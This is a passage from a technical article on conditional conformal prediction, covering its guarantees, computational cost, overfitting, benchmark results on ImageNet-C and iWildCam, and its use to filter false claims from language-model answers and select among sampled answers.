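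The theorem guarantees coverage under weightings by the predicted probabilities, so coverage within an actual experiment depends on how well the regression predicts which experiment an image came from. The test images also came from the same 14 experiments as the calibration images, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a new experiment. Gibbs and colleagues also used the calibration images to rescale the network's probabilities before computing the scores. Strictly, this breaks the exchangeability of calibration and test scores, but the rescaling fits only one number, so it should make little difference.

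### Running time

When F has no penalty, most of the computing time is spent fitting one quantile regression to the calibration set. Gibbs and colleagues timed the method on a 2020 laptop and found that the time depended much more on the number of functions in F than on the number of calibration cases. Updating the first regression for each new input was substantially faster than fitting a new one.

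The kernel version is slower because it can't use these updates, and each step of its search for a cutoff solves a problem that grows with the calibration set. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured 1.5 seconds per new input with 300 calibration cases and 30 seconds with 1,000. At those speeds, 30,000 new inputs would take 12.5 hours with 300 cases and more than ten days with 1,000. Correia and Louizos therefore used only 300 calibration cases for this method.

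### Irrelevant features and wider regions

Adding functions to F gives more guarantees but usually makes the regions larger. Gibbs and colleagues showed this with a simulation in which the outcome was standard normal and unrelated to the features, so the best 90% interval was −1.64 to 1.64 for every input. F contained the constant and all the features. As the number of features grew, marginal coverage stayed close to the target, but the intervals became longer and coverage under the worst weighting in F moved further from 90%, because the threshold function was fitting chance patterns in the calibration scores. The theorem still holds, because it concerns coverage averaged over calibration sets.

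Plain quantile regression did worse, and its largest coverage error grew much faster with the number of features. Its marginal coverage also falls below the target level at the ratio mentioned earlier, one function for every 20 calibration cases (which would be about 33 functions for 650 cases). Conditional conformal prediction kept its marginal coverage at that ratio.

A penalty can limit overfitting. In a simulation with 50 features and only 200 calibration cases, marginal coverage was nearly exact with either a ridge or a kernel penalty, whether Gibbs and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance or chose it by cross-validation. With a penalty, however, the exact guarantee holds only for weightings built from the unpenalised functions.

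### Regions with hundreds of categories

Correia and Louizos obtained much larger regions when they used the method as a baseline for their own. They tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories, altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, at five levels of severity. They calibrated on 300 clean photographs and tested on 30,000 corrupted ones, with a 90% coverage target. The score was one minus the predicted probability of a category.

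The table gives average coverage and the average number of categories per region. The "optimal" columns show split conformal prediction calibrated on labelled images with the same corruption as the test images. This is the best a single threshold can do with this score, but it requires labels the user would normally lack.

| Severity | Split, coverage | Split, size | Optimal, coverage | Optimal, size | Conditional, coverage | Conditional, size |
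|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 89.8% | 10.7 | 88.9% | 548.5 |
| 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 89.9% | 80.1 | 85.6% | 635.7 |
| 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 89.7% | 338.6 | 84.9% | 754.4 |

At the lowest severity, conditional conformal prediction gave regions about 51 times as large as the optimal ones. One version of Correia and Louizos's method, which reweights the calibration scores using unlabelled corrupted images, reached 92.7% coverage with regions averaging 17.8 categories.

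The method did even worse on iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in which the test images come from different cameras. The method had 67.7% coverage with 109.6 categories per region, while ordinary split conformal prediction had 79.6% coverage with 24.4 categories.

Correia and Louizos say F should describe the expected changes in the inputs, but they had no clear way to define it for these data, so they used a general kernel on the classifier's vector of scores. They attribute part of the extra size to the method's stronger conditional guarantee. For iWildCam, they suggest that the kernel may not capture the change between cameras, or that very uneven category sizes may have disturbed the fit.

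The guarantee probably didn't apply to these tests, because it covers changes in how often different inputs occur only if the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Corruption is likely to change that relation. A classifier that is right 80% of the time at a given confidence on clean photographs may be right less often at the same confidence on foggy ones.

The weak penalty may also explain some of the sets' size. With a Gaussian kernel, the new image's trial score can raise its own threshold by up to (1 − α)/(2λ(n + 1)). Correia and Louizos set λ to 0.005, which gives a maximum rise of 0.9/(2 × 0.005 × 301), or about 0.30, if their software defines the penalty as Gibbs and colleagues do. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and most of the 1,000 categories score close to 1, so a rise of 0.30 can be enough to admit nearly all of them. In the crime experiment, λ was about 1, so the maximum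 rise was less than 0.001. The ImageNet-C result is therefore more a warning about using a flexible F with few calibration cases than evidence about the method with a few well-chosen groups.

### Filtering the claims in an answer

A language model's answer can contain both true and false claims. *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses conditional conformal prediction to filter out doubtful claims. Each claim in the answer gets a confidence score, and the user keeps those that score above a threshold. The aim is that, with a chosen probability, no false claim remains.

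To calibrate the threshold, the user needs answers whose claims have been checked. Suppose one such answer has four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the second and fourth are false. A threshold of 0.7 is the lowest that removes both false claims, so 0.7 is the answer's nonconformity score. This threshold also removes the true claim scored 0.6.

Earlier filters used one threshold for all prompts, so they could let through false claims more often on some topics than on others. Cherian and colleagues instead fitted a threshold that depends on features of the prompt, so the guarantee holds for every group or weighting of prompts in F.

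Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies and medical questions. For the medical questions, they used 100 random splits of the data, each with 2,354 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts. Strict filtering kept only 24% of claims on average. To keep more, they trained the confidence score to maximise the number of claims left after calibration, which requires calculating how the fitted threshold responds to small changes in the score. The average share of claims kept rose to 39%.

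They also proposed keeping more of the answer by weakening the guarantee. A rule assigns each prompt its own confidence level, and the regression uses that level in the prompt's pinball loss. With a rule designed to keep at least 70% of the claims, most answers met that goal, and the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. For one question about shingles, the stated probability was 63% instead of 90%. The reader gets a fuller answer, but with a substantial chance that it contains an error.

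The guarantee still holds when the levels vary, if the rule that sets them comes from separate data and uses only the prompt. The share of answers without false claims is then at least the average stated probability, both for all prompts together and within each group in F. The stated probability is guaranteed among prompts given about 60%, for example, only if F also contains the indicator of that group.

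### Selecting among sampled answers

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the same approach to whole answers. The language model generates several answers to a prompt, and another model, the verifier, scores each one, with lower scores being better. The user keeps every answer that scores at or below a threshold, and coverage means that at least one kept answer is correct. The nonconformity score of a calibration prompt is therefore the lowest verifier score among its correct answers.

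The threshold depends on how difficult the prompt appears to be. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Ye and colleagues measured how much the sampled answers disagreed and how badly the verifier rated them, then separated the 7.5% of prompts that looked hardest from the rest. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Flickr8k, a set of photographs to be captioned, they made the threshold a quadratic function of the average verifier score. On both, they measured coverage in five equal-sized groups ordered by difficulty.

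The table compares their method against using a single threshold and against keeping the same number of top answers for every prompt. The version of their method in the table includes a ridge penalty and a slightly stricter confidence level.

| Data and target | Method | Overall coverage | Worst group | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 70% | Fixed number | 73.4% | 55.9% | 1.00 |
| | Single threshold | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 |
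| | Conditional | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 |
| GSM8K, 95% | Fixed number | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| | Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| | Conditional | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |
| Flickr8k, 97% | Fixed number | 96.4% | 93.2% | 1.00 |
| | Single threshold | 95.6% | 85.2% | 1.84 |
| | Conditional | 97.3% | 95.2% | 1.42 |

The conditional method clearly helped on TriviaQA, where it raised coverage in the worst group by 20 points compared with a single threshold while adding only 0.09 answers per prompt. On GSM8K, the top answer alone was correct 96.4% of the time. The conditional method kept almost all five sampled answers to gain about two points in the worst group, and its coverage there varied between splits with a standard deviation of three points.

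Nearly all of the improvement on TriviaQA came from letting the threshold depend on the prompt. Plain quantile regression reached 68.7% in the worst group, and conditional conformal prediction without the extra adjustments reached 68.9%, both with 0.97 answers per prompt. With only two groups, including the trial score in the fit should change little. The gap was larger on simulated data with 10,000 calibration prompts (84.3% against 88.7%). Ye and colleagues attribute this gap to the conformal correction, but another difference between the two fits probably explains most of it, because one extra case among 10,000 should barely move the threshold.

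Selection also can't help if none of the sampled answers is correct. At an 80% target on TriviaQA, coverage in the worst group was 76.3% for both plain quantile regression and the conditional method. The stricter level kept more answers overall but left this figure unchanged, which suggests that the samples for the remaining hard questions contained no correct answer.

Another version shortens the list by dropping all answers generated after the accepted answer with the highest verifier score. At the same target, this reduced the average number of answers from 1.69 to 1.21, but overall coverage fell to 76.2%. The coverage theorem doesn't apply to the shortened list, because the highest-scoring answer can be wrong and the only correct one may be among those dropped.

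The stricter level is meant to guarantee overall coverage for the particular calibration set used, with a failure probability of at most δ. In the simulations, Ye and colleagues set δ to 0.90, so the guarantee needs to hold for only one calibration set in ten. It also doesn't apply to coverage within each group.

### Choosing groups before and after seeing the failures

The user chooses which groups and weightings get a guarantee, and that choice can't be made from the data alone. In the crime experiment, Gibbs and colleagues put racial make-up in the unpenalised part and left age to the penalised kernel part. Coverage was then too low for communities with many older residents. A user who cared about age would have put the percentage aged 65 or over in the unpenalised part too. Gibbs and colleagues recommend using subject knowledge to decide which features matter most.

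The choice also affects how good the results look. On TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues compared three sets of features at a 70% target. Overall coverage was between 70% and 71% for all three, but coverage in the worst group was 53.2% when the threshold depended only on disagreement between answers, 57.4% when it depended only on the verifier's ratings, and 69.2% when it depended on the two groups they chose. They measured worst-group coverage on those same two groups, so the comparison shows that calibrating on a group improves coverage in that group. It doesn't show that these features would improve coverage on hard questions defined in another way.

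A user may also discover a neglected group only after checking coverage. One small adjustment in response does little harm, but many can do more. Suppose 20 separate groups have 100 calibration cases each, and a single threshold gives each group a true coverage of 90%. By chance, the group with the most errors will show an error rate of about 15.6%. If the user gives that group its own threshold, its true coverage rises to about 94%, and coverage in the other 19 groups falls to about 89.7%.

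If the user instead gives separate thresholds to the ten groups with the most errors, coverage in the other ten falls to about 88%, because their shared calibration set no longer includes the groups with unusually large errors. Giving all 20 groups their own thresholds would avoid this, because the choice of groups would no longer depend on the errors.

To keep the exact guarantee, the user can look for failures in one set of labelled cases, choose F, and then calibrate on a second set. Measuring the final coverage requires a third set, because reusing the cases used to find a failure would bias the test of whether the new thresholds had corrected it.
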